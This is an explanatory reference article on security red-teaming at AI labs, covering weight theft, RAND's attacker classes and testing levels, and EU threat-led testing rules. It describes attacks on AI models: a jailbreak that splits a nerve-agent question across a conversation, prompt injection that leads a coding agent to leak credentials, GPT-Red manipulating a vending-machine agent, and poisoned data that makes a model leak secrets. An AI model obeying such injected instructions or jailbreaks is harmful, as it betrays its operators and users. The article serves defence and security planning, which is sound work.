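# Security red-teaming at AI labs: what it is meant to catch and how widely it is done

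## What security red-teaming is and how it differs from testing a model

Security red-teaming is an attack that an organisation orders on itself. The testers, who may be employees or an outside firm, have permission and a goal, such as reaching a particular server. They pursue it as a real attacker would, by breaking into networks and accounts, deceiving staff and sometimes entering the building. Companies in many industries buy this service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives two purposes for it at AI labs: preventing the theft of trained models and the research behind them, and finding ways in which someone could sabotage important computing work. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI labs, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. This conflict of interest is more relevant to how much testing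 they recommend than to the purposes they give for it.

AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model produce harmful or unintended output, usually through carefully chosen requests. This practice, called model red-teaming, does not test whether someone could steal the model.

### What a developer has to protect

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the current limit of capability, owns several things worth stealing, most obviously the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in 2024 as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers want to protect the model's architecture and every stage from the training data onwards, but they expect an attacker to target the final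 trained weights first. Those weights hold the result of the whole investment in compact form. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, points out that a competitor who copied them could run the model, retrain it or sell access to it at almost no further cost.

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights. As long as customers use a model through the developer's own service, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can filter requests, close an account or fix a flaw for everyone at once. It can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. According to Gekker and colleagues, retraining on relatively few examples can also remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact, and the thief can then pass on the unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the result to a model whose weights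 a developer has released openly, except that the thief has no reputation, legal position or business to lose. According to the report, no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, so the argument rests on how the technology works rather than on experience.

Research know-how is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals the methods gets that saving without the years of work. A model's weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so someone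 who steals the weights can learn part of the know-how too.

Training code records how a developer builds its models, and someone who can change it can also sabotage a model during training without copying anything. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a system. They are valuable mainly for the access they give, and a developer can cancel and replace them if it learns of the theft. Customer data may include medical or business secrets. Like model weights, it cannot be recalled once stolen, but its theft harms the customers first.

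### Scans, tests, audits and bounties

Several other kinds of security check have similar names, and how much a developer's claim means depends on which check it ran. In a vulnerability scan, which is mostly automatic, a program looks for known weaknesses, such as outdated software, and only lists them. In a penetration test, people exploit the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) complains that these two terms are often used interchangeably. It says red-team exercises differ from penetration tests in their focus, because the red team copies the habits of a particular adversary, or class of adversaries, to see how the organisation would stand up to it.

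The US standards agency NIST makes a slightly different distinction, listing red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing in its catalogue of security controls. A penetration test may take place largely in a laboratory, on systems the testers have studied in full beforehand, while a red-team exercise should reflect real conditions and may include deceptive emails, telephone calls and looking over someone's shoulder. In its glossary, NIST adds that the simulated attack targets the organisation's missions or business processes. The difference is therefore one of degree, and a company that reports a "penetration test" may have done something close to a red-team exercise, or something much smaller.

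An audit compares an organisation's controls and records with a standard, and the auditor does not have to attack anything. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It brings in many testers with varied ideas, but they choose their own targets from the systems the developer allows them to test.

| Activity | Target | Attacker's goal | What the defenders know beforehand | Typical output |
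|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Machines and software on a list | None; a program looks for known flaws | Everything; they often run it themselves | List of flaws to repair |
| Penetration test | A defined set of systems | To exploit flaws and see how far they lead | Usually the dates and the systems | Report on the flaws exploited, with advice on repairs |
| Audit | Controls and records | None; the auditor looks for departures from a standard | The standard and the dates | Opinion or certificate, with a list of gaps |
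| Bug bounty | Products and systems that the developer opens to outsiders | Any flaw that earns a payment | That strangers may probe at any time | Separate reports of single flaws |
| Security red-teaming | The organisation: networks, accounts, staff, premises | A chosen asset, such as the weights | Often nothing, apart from a few managers | Account of the route taken and of what the defenders noticed |
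| Model red-teaming | A model, or a product that contains one | A harmful or unintended answer or action | The plan of the test; the developer's safety staff often arrange it | Prompts and answers, graded by risk |

The column on prior knowledge matters because advance warning limits what an exercise can show. If the security staff know that an attack will come on Tuesday, the exercise can still find weaknesses, but it can't show whether anyone would have noticed an intruder on an ordinary day. Gekker and colleagues therefore want any specification for such exercises to state when the testers may work without the security team's knowledge.

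### One lab, two assignments

An imaginary lab, Tarnfield, sells one model and keeps the weights of its successor on a storage server. It hires four testers.

Tarnfield first gives the four testers an ordinary customer account and asks them to make the model it sells explain how to produce a nerve agent, which the model should refuse to do. After nine days and some 600 attempts, one of them finds that the model answers if the question is split into pieces over a long conversation. Tarnfield can now train the model against that pattern, filter its answers and use the conversation to test later versions. It still doesn't know how many other patterns would work. If the testers had failed, it would know only that four people couldn't do it in nine days. Either way, it has learned nothing about the server, because the testers used only the chat window.

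Then Tarnfield asks the same four people to reach the server that holds the new weights. One of them calls the help desk, posing as an engineer who has lost her phone, and a clerk resets the engineer's login. In the engineer's account, the team finds a script that contains a key a colleague once pasted in. The key opens the system that schedules training runs, which has permission to read the weights. To prove they got in, the testers open a harmless file that Tarnfield had placed next to the weights. They copy nothing. Nobody at Tarnfield notices the break-in until the testers' report comes in.

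An attack path is a chain of accounts, permissions and systems like this one, leading from a first foothold to a protected asset. Tarnfield can break this path in at least three places: the help desk, the script and the scheduler's permissions. It has also learned that its monitoring missed the whole intrusion, but it still does not know whether another path avoids the help desk, or whether a state intelligence service would have needed any of these mistakes. The exercise produced no information about what the model will tell a customer.

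Fixing the model doesn't make up for neglecting the lab's security, or the reverse. If Tarnfield trains the model to refuse every trick the testers found but doesn't fix the help desk, a thief can still steal the weights and train the refusals out. And if it secures only the server, any customer can still ask about nerve agents by splitting the question into smaller ones.

### Why the two are confused

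In a lab's documents, "red-teaming" without further explanation usually means testing a model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way throughout. The testers are specialists in fields such as medicine, law or biology, and a typical finding consists of a prompt, the model's answer and a grade for the risk. In one case, testers noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice. The paper's list of test areas includes "cybersecurity", which here means whether the model could help somebody find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The paper also quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which refers to "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That phrase could equally describe what a network test looks for, but the order's examples are harmful or discriminatory outputs.

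The vocabulary has since moved even closer to that of network security. In December 2025 OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* under the heading "Security". It describes automated red-teaming that attacks the agent in OpenAI's web browser. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys a stranger.

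OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, takes this further. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. It competes against a group of defending models in staged scenarios. Each scenario defines what GPT-Red may control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find better attacks.

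OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on situations outside its training. In a copy of an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the victim, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI used the attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against it. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and the last one measures the model against the attacker used to train it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and attacks through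 images, which OpenAI leaves to human testers.

A successful attack in GPT-Red's tests means that a model handed over a key it could access. The tests could be mistaken for tests of OpenAI's own defences because the sample attacks listed by The Hacker News (2026) include stealing credentials for Amazon's cloud, forwarding keys and switching off two-factor authentication, which an intruder in a company network would also want to do. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red does not cover the servers that hold OpenAI's weights, so it is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI attacks those servers.

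### Where the two overlap

The separation breaks down once an AI agent works inside the developer's network. An agent here is a model that can take actions such as reading files, running programs or sending messages. Suppose Tarnfield gives a coding agent credentials for the code store and lets it read error reports from the public and repair the faults. An attacker submits an error report containing a hidden instruction, the agent runs the attacker's program on an internal machine, and the program sends the credentials out. By tricking the model, the attacker has gained access to the network and can continue along the path the testers took after the call to the help desk.

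Agents do fall for such tricks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse a public competition, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and one success among thousands of attempts is weak evidence of how likely a hijacking is in a given office. The competition also used staged scenarios, not a lab's internal tools. Still, a developer that gives an agent access to its network cannot assume that the agent will ignore a stranger's instructions.

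Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, conclude from such cases that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two communities should merge. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the software around it. A red team is meant to imitate a real attacker, so it falls short if it tests only the model or only the software. Parts that are safe on their own can also fail when combined.

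Sinha and colleagues base their account of the current divide on a review of 99 published papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory agreement with the host, the scanning or the network exploitation that are part of an ordinary security exercise. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what company teams do privately, though the gap between the two fields in this published work is wide. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt the older field's habits, especially realistic descriptions of the attacker and written rules of engagement, which set the scope, limits and legal protection of a test. Bug bounties can supply some of that protection for outside testers. Cyber teams would gain people who know how models fail. The researchers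 say cyber red-teaming absorbed the internet and cloud computing in the same way.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the arguments for keeping security red-teaming and model testing separate, which are that software and AI systems differ in kind, that each needs its own channels for reporting flaws, and that the rules of cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a young field. They reply that the weaknesses are the same even if the systems differ. That reply is not quite convincing, because their own paper lists differences with practical consequences. A programmer can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on a fix. They answer that conventional security also has flaws that can't be fixed, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The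 two kinds of team also look for different harms. A cyber team worries mainly about harm to the organisation, while a model tester may worry about a user's mental health, for which a lab needs a psychologist more than a network specialist.

The case for joint teams is good when testing a lab that uses many agents, and Gekker and colleagues also want testers who know both fields. But under a merged definition, a developer that tests its models every day and has never attacked its own network would count as doing red-teaming. Measuring how common security red-teaming is therefore requires the narrower definition, which includes an attack on an agent only if the goal is to get into the developer's own systems.

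### Six grades of evidence

What developers publish about their security tests ranges from nothing to detailed results. The scale below grades these disclosures. It was created for this reference, and no standards body uses it. Each developer receives the highest grade that any of its public statements on security red-teaming earns. The example sentences and the firm in them are invented.

1. No statement. "We red-team every model for harmful outputs before release." The sentence concerns the model only, so for this purpose it equals silence.
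2. General promise. "We test our defences regularly and will keep improving them." The tests could be anything from a scan upwards.
3. Specific promise. "Once a year we will have a red team try to reach our model weights." A reader can ask a year later whether it happened.
4. Stated exercise. "In March our red team spent six weeks attacking the systems that store our weights." The developer now claims a past event, and the public has only its word.
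5. Named outside tester. "In March the security firm Northgate spent six weeks attacking the systems that store our weights." Northgate could contradict a false claim, though a contract may forbid it to say much.
6. Published findings. "Northgate reached a copy of the weights on day 19 through a contractor's account; its summary and our repairs appear below." Outsiders can judge what the testers tried and how far they got.

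The second and third grades cover promises, the fourth and fifth cover claims that something was done, and only the sixth requires a result that outsiders can see. The scale measures what the public can check, which reveals little about how safe a developer is. A company may run excellent exercises but keep quiet about them, since a list of its weak points would also help attackers, and it would then get the lowest grade. A high grade can also make a developer look safer than it is. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations often give red teams too few resources or forbid the methods a real attacker would use, and hiring a famous firm does not fix either problem.

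## Expert analysis: which attackers and routes the tests should cover

The attacker a red team imitates determines how much money the team needs and which methods it must be free to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the main public attempt to describe those attackers for AI labs. It lists the ways of stealing a frontier model, estimates who could carry them out, and sets out the protection and testing that each kind of attacker calls for. The study covers only theft of the weights, not sabotage of a model during training, which Gekker and colleagues also want red teams to look for.

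The evidence comes from interviews and written sources such as academic papers, government documents and press coverage. The number of interviewees is 32 in the methods chapter but 31 in the conclusion. Of the 32, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The rest came from government national-security work, the security industry and research on insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access. The labs' staff know the systems, but they also influenced a list of demands on their own employers.

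RAND lists 38 attack vectors, its term for single techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The researchers included a technique if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The experts then estimated how likely one operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with the technique against an average technology company with only basic protection. Scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The researchers disregarded an expert's claim that a technique was impossible for a class of attacker if that class had already used it.

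### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines people, time, money and what the attacker has in place at the start. The figures in the table are upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No tools or access in place | Hobbyist hackers |
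| OC2 | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Large attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has the access but far less money and skill | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
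| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. So a lab may know which country is interested in its models without knowing which class of attack to expect, because that depends on how badly the country wants them.

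The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. The definition is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND thought no one could yet reach SL5 and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. It lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, but says the list is not a formal standard.

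A defence against a given technique is first required at the lowest security level whose attackers have a feasibility score above 1 for that technique. Bribing an employee, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a programme against disloyal insiders is not required until SL3. A lab can meet every requirement of SL2 without one, even though RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

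### Where a red team would look

The 38 techniques fall into nine categories, and the attacker can choose among them. RAND stresses that heavy investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A red team allowed to attack only the network can therefore say little about the lab's security as a whole. Testers would look for quite different things in each category, and in several, the law or common decency stops them well short of what a real attacker would do.

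**Running unauthorised code** means getting one of the lab's machines to carry out the attacker's commands. The easiest way is to use a flaw that the software's maker has fixed but the lab has not yet patched, and testers can search for these with the same tools that criminals use. Zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, are harder to obtain, and RAND gives market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each. A red team may not have one that works on the lab's software, but it can assume that an attacker does, start from a machine the lab gives it access to, and find out what else it can reach from there.

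To test for credential theft, the team looks for keys left in code, staff who can be talked into a password reset, and accounts with more rights than their owners need. Codes sent by text message offer limited protection, since criminals can reportedly pay $400 a month for a service that gets past this kind of second check. RAND's researchers were particularly concerned about people with emergency access to sensitive material, for instance in the legal department, because that access bypasses many defences and some of these people know little about technology.

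**Undermining the access control system.** An attacker can target the login system itself rather than steal someone's credentials. Anyone who obtains the secret key that the system uses to sign access tokens can forge their own. Only a few states can break the encryption, and a hired team would not attempt it. The team would look for programming errors in the login system and check how well the lab protects its signing keys.

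An attacker who finds one unguarded copy of a model's weights can steal them even if every other copy is well protected. Backups, files left over from training and researchers' temporary copies may all contain the weights, and the security team may not know that they exist. Searching for these copies is tedious but needs no rare skill, so testers can do it thoroughly. The search should also cover incorrect settings and old, neglected ways of logging in.

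**AI-specific routes.** Three of the five techniques in this category let an attacker run code through the model or the software around it, as happened with the hijacked coding agent. RAND expects more vulnerabilities here than in older kinds of software, because developers build AI tools quickly and from many outside components. The other two techniques require no break-in, because the attacker sends the model many queries and either calculates the weights from the answers or trains an imitation on them. Experts' views on calculating the weights ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, and researchers have already recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way. A red team would send suspicious patterns of queries and see whether the lab notices and cuts off the account.

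**Unusual access to data or networks** includes hidden microphones, tapped cables, attacks on computers with no internet connection, and side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as sound or power use. According to RAND, many people consider the full weights too large to leak through a side channel, though the experts differed widely on side-channel attacks in general. The key that decrypts the weights is far smaller, so testers would look for places where someone could record a machine or keyboard from nearby.

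**Physical access.** The seven techniques range from a memory stick dropped in the car park to a military takeover. A charging cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely costs $180. Testers can come in dressed as cleaners, leave such a cable on a desk and go through discarded equipment. Labs will not let testers stage an armed raid, so labs have to assess their defences against one on paper.

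**Supply chain.** The attacker breaks into a company that supplies the lab with software, hardware or services. RAND's examples include chat programs, processors and air conditioning. A lab has no right to authorise an attack on another company, so its red team would assume the supplier had already been breached, start from a supplier's account or a doctored software update, and see what it could reach.

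**Human intelligence.** An agent who wants an employee's help can hide who he works for and pose as someone who shares the employee's belief that the lab should be more open or should slow down. The experts gave bribery and extortion a 60–80% chance of success for the most capable OC3 attackers and for OC4, and more than 80% for OC5. They scored placing a trained candidate in a job at the lab at 1 for attackers up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Testers can make a suspicious offer to staff and count how many report it, but they cannot threaten anyone's family, so the exercise is a better test of whether people report an approach than of whether they would resist a determined one.

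Placing a candidate is one of eight techniques that score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for states. A red team imitating a criminal gang is right to leave these techniques out, but its failure to reach the weights is then evidence only about gangs. The class of attacker is therefore the most important detail for a lab to include when it announces such a result.

### What testing each level requires

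The testing requirements are cumulative, so each level includes everything below it.

At SL1 the lab's own security staff look for flaws at least once a year. Nobody has to attack anything.

At SL2, an accredited outside firm has to review the system and carry out a penetration test before it can be considered secure, and the lab has to run a bug bounty. The security team also sends colleagues fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up their passwords, and trains those who fall for them. RAND classes the outside test as red-teaming and describes SL2 as the level where red-teaming and similar practices first appear. Under the narrower definition used here, however, a lab could meet SL2 without a red-team exercise, because a penetration test is enough.

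Full security red-teaming begins at SL3. The lab must hire an elite outside team, typically including people who have worked in leading groups that find and exploit software flaws, and pay it enough to mount complicated attacks, though RAND gives no figure. The testers receive the system's design and code (white-box testing) and an employee's credentials, so that they can act as a disloyal insider. They may request any further access they need to test other parts of the system. They must focus especially on the login system and the weight interface, the software or hardware through which authorised users and programs reach the weights. The lab's own staff also test the network continuously, and testers try to get into the buildings.

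Giving a hired red team the system's design documents makes up for some of the preparation it lacks. From OC3 upwards, a lab has to assume that an intruder already has unexpected access, has a zero-day, or has studied the system for longer than its developers have. A team hired for a few weeks cannot match that. The documents matter even more at the upper levels, because no security firm can field the 100 people of an OC4 operation for a year, let alone the 1,000 of OC5. Any test against those classes therefore has to begin partway through the attack.

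SL4 adds such tests. By this level the weights sit in a protected setup, a server or a whole data centre that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few controlled connections. The lab places a program inside the setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself and to contact a computer on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed. Experience on government networks suggests that this check is useful. One expert told RAND that tests of this kind find unintended communication about 300 times a year on classified networks, which should have no connection to the internet. A human team also starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for imaginative ways to get data out. Others continuously research new attacks on the weight interface, and test the guards and locks around the setup. The outside team must now have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence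 services, which considerably narrows the choice of firms.

SL5 adds only a permanent group of top specialists who search for zero-days and other unknown flaws in anything the lab's security relies on. RAND compares the group to Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws in widely used software.

The list specifies who should test and what they should receive, but it sets no interval for the elite team's exercises and does not call for publishing any results. A lab could therefore follow the SL3 testing measures fully and still earn the lowest of the six grades of evidence.

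### Testing each layer on its own

RAND's strictest testing rule, listed among general company policies, applies from SL3 upwards. A lab must maintain independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if an attacker has defeated all the others. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. In any review, including a red-team exercise, testers examine each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer does.

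Suppose that Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, has repaired its help desk and now relies on two layers: the login system, and a device on the storage server that lets data out only very slowly, whoever asks for it. The four testers return and spend six weeks trying to get past the login system, without success. In an ordinary exercise they would report that they did not reach the weights, and the second layer would go untested. Under the stricter rule, Tarnfield then gives them an administrator's login and tells them to get the weights out past the device. Within two days they find a maintenance connection that bypasses it. The system has failed, even though nobody could have used that connection while the login system held.

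The rule makes sense against attackers who may acquire a zero-day for the login system at any time. Tarnfield would then be relying entirely on a device that did not work. RAND adds that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is a different task from defending against one with fifty, so the number of layers grows with the class of attacker.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two scoring methods can differ. In it, each layer has a 90% chance of withstanding a particular team, and the layers fail independently.

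| Layers | Chance that the team gets through all of them to the weights | Chance that at least one layer fails its own test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 57% |

As a lab adds layers, it becomes almost certain to pass a test that checks only whether the team reached the weights, and more likely to fail the test that RAND proposes. The middle column is also too optimistic for real systems, because one flaw may defeat two layers that run on the same operating system. An exercise that ends at the first layer will not reveal such a flaw's effect on the second.

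Testing layers separately does not show whether security staff would notice an intruder on the way to the weights, or how well an attacker could combine small weaknesses in different places, which RAND admits its list of single techniques does not capture either. A lab needs ordinary exercises to test both. The rule could also make honest labs look bad. A lab that reports "our testers broke through one of four layers" sounds less secure than one that reports "our testers did not reach the weights", even if the first lab tested far more thoroughly and is much harder to steal from.

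### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, including states, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

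If the first position is right, the extra tests at SL4 and SL5 are mostly a waste of money, and a lab should concentrate on doing the SL3 exercise well. If the second is right, passing a test does not show that a lab could keep out the most determined states, and testing is useful only for stopping everyone else. The interviews cannot settle which is right, but RAND gives reasons to suspect that its scores understate the danger. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will understate what states do. A state that has already built its tools can also reuse them for much less than they cost to develop, so estimates based on the full price of an attack are misleading. Both points count against the first position, but they do not establish that defence is hopeless.

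The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 list allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. An insider attack could start with any of these people, but a red team that receives one employee's credentials tests only one of those starting points, and the choice of employee can decide the outcome of the test.

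The use of decoys was also disputed. At SL3, a lab should place a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and set an alarm to go off when somebody opens it. Many experts thought these decoys were ineffective. A red team can at least test whether the alarm works in a given lab, as long as the lab doesn't mention the decoys in the documents it gives the team.

Experts agreed that insiders are a danger and that nobody yet knows how well the AI-specific attacks work. RAND expects both those attacks and the defences against them to change quickly, so the AI section of a test plan copied from the 2024 list will go out of date fastest.

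### Know-how that leaves in a conversation

All of these tests are designed for an attacker who wants a particular file. In a second RAND study, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same framework to research know-how. The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier study, and six are specific to know-how: watching the lab from outside, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that causes a model to collect or leak secrets later. The evidence is more limited than it is for theft of the weights. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. They judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the answers into a five-point scale.

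The study's five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the same-numbered weight security level, adapted where necessary, including its testing requirements. A lab that wants the third level of protection for its know-how therefore also needs testing by a well-funded outside team with code and credentials.

A red team told to steal know-how would have a much vaguer assignment than one told to steal model weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move all that data through a few exits where the lab can measure what passes. Know-how lacks what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "size defense". Participants in their workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the idea underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such a conversation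 leaves no record for security staff to find, so an exercise cannot easily show whether they would have noticed it.

It is also harder to tell whether testers have succeeded in stealing a research secret than in reaching the weights. They can show they reached the weights by opening a harmless file stored next to them, without touching the weights themselves. Getting a researcher to talk yields fragments, and an expert in the field has to judge whether a competitor could use them. By then the testers have learned the secret themselves, which can't be undone. A lab could instead circulate an invented method within one group and see whether the testers return with it, though its researchers might soon notice that the method doesn't work.

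Compartmentalisation, the central principle for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is easier to test. It means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete picture. A red team can use the credentials of someone in one group to try to obtain another group's documents. It can also ask the lab's internal AI tools for them, since the same researchers warn that a coding assistant with wide access to the code may reveal material to people without permission to see it.

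The experts judged that even OC1 attackers could use several of the routes, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. A red team can find the first two and check whether former employees' accounts still work, but it can't check what those people tell their next employer.

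## How an exercise against a lab is run

The most detailed public procedures for security red-teaming come from finance, where regulators fear that an attack on one large institution could spread to others. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a voluntary scheme that countries can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes full red-team exercises, which it calls "threat-led penetration tests", compulsory for the largest banks and stock exchanges, among others. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the details and closely follows TIBER-EU. Where the two differ, the regulation takes precedence (European Central Bank, 2025). The Bank of England runs a similar scheme called CBEST.

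Each EU test involves five parties. A small control team inside the bank runs it. Everyone else who defends the bank, including suppliers' staff, is on the blue team and doesn't know about the test. An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, researches who might attack the bank and how. The testers carry out the attacks. A test manager from a public authority approves the main documents, follows the test week by week and can refuse to recognise it if the bank breaks the rules.

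Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval. The ECB gives cost and effort as the reasons for not testing more often. Banks run simpler tests in between, at least once a year for critical systems, according to the Austrian financial regulator's guidance, FMA's *DORA*. A single threat-led test can take more than a year:

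| Stage | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Contracts, and a list of targets approved by the board |
| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks as a guide | Report on likely attackers, with at least three scenarios |
| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks as a guide | Expected routes, forbidden methods, timetable |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | Log of every action the testers take |
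| Reports and joint review | Up to 10 weeks | One report from the testers and one from the defenders |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has checked the reports | Repairs, with people responsible and dates |

AI labs could adopt most of this. The ECB says that any type of organisation can use the framework and that countries may extend it beyond finance. But no public authority acts as test manager for AI labs, so none approves the targets, attends the weekly meetings or signs a certificate at the end. There is also no common rule on how long a lab's exercise must last or how experienced the testers must be.

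### Choosing the adversary and the goal

The bank begins by listing its critical functions and the systems that support them. For each system in the test, it sets at least one flag, an objective such as reading or changing particular data. Meanwhile, the threat intelligence provider collects what an attacker could learn from outside, including leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own and employees' social media posts. The provider then proposes scenarios, each based on a likely attacker, and the bank picks at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must cover an interruption of service, tampering with data and a loss of confidential information.

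A lab's equivalents would be shutting down the service its customers use, altering its training code and copying its model weights. A lab that tests only for theft leaves out the first two.

EU rules for testing banks allow only one of the chosen scenarios to be speculative. The others must imitate attackers who currently threaten the bank, using methods from real attacks. Labs would find this harder without a confirmed theft of model weights to imitate. The early steps could copy ordinary break-ins at technology companies, but the scenario writers would have to guess at the last steps.

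The list of targets is also the first record a reader of the results needs. Under EU rules, it names every critical function and gives reasons for any the bank left out of the test. Even a function the bank included may go untested, because the testers follow the scenarios and may not reach it. The authority's final certificate must mention any such gap. A lab under no such rule can announce that a red team attacked "the systems that hold our weights" when the team attacked only the research servers. The servers that answer customers also hold the weights, and RAND points out that they are harder to isolate because customers need constant access over the internet.

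### Permission and limits

Much of what testers do would be a crime without written permission, so their plan states which methods they may use and how far they may go in deceiving staff. The European Commission bans destroying equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupting critical functions and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. It also requires outside testers to carry insurance covering misconduct and negligence. The ECB also wants contracts to rule out blackmail, threats and bribery, so a team's failure to reach its target doesn't show that a bribed employee would fail.

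A bank cannot give permission to test its suppliers' systems, so the ECB advises banks to write a right to test into their contracts with technology companies. This matters even more for a lab that rents its computers from a cloud company. If the contract doesn't include this right, the testers have to stop where the cloud company's systems begin, and the report should mark those systems as untested.

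TIBER-EU tests run on live systems and can cause them to crash or lose data. The bank checks beforehand that it can restore its backups, and the control team can halt the test at any time. A lab in the middle of an expensive training run may prefer to give the testers a copy of the system. A copy is safer, but it rarely includes the forgotten accounts and old scripts that an intruder would use in the live system. If the testers find no attack path in the copy, the lab still doesn't know whether the live system has one.

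### Who knows about the test

Only the control team, the board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority know about the test, and they refer to the bank by a code name. The Commission wants this secrecy so that the defenders behave as usual. If the secret gets out, the test manager can refuse to recognise the test.

The control team includes people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. When an analyst spots the testers and raises the alarm, the report reaches someone who knows it is an exercise and can prevent a call to the police.

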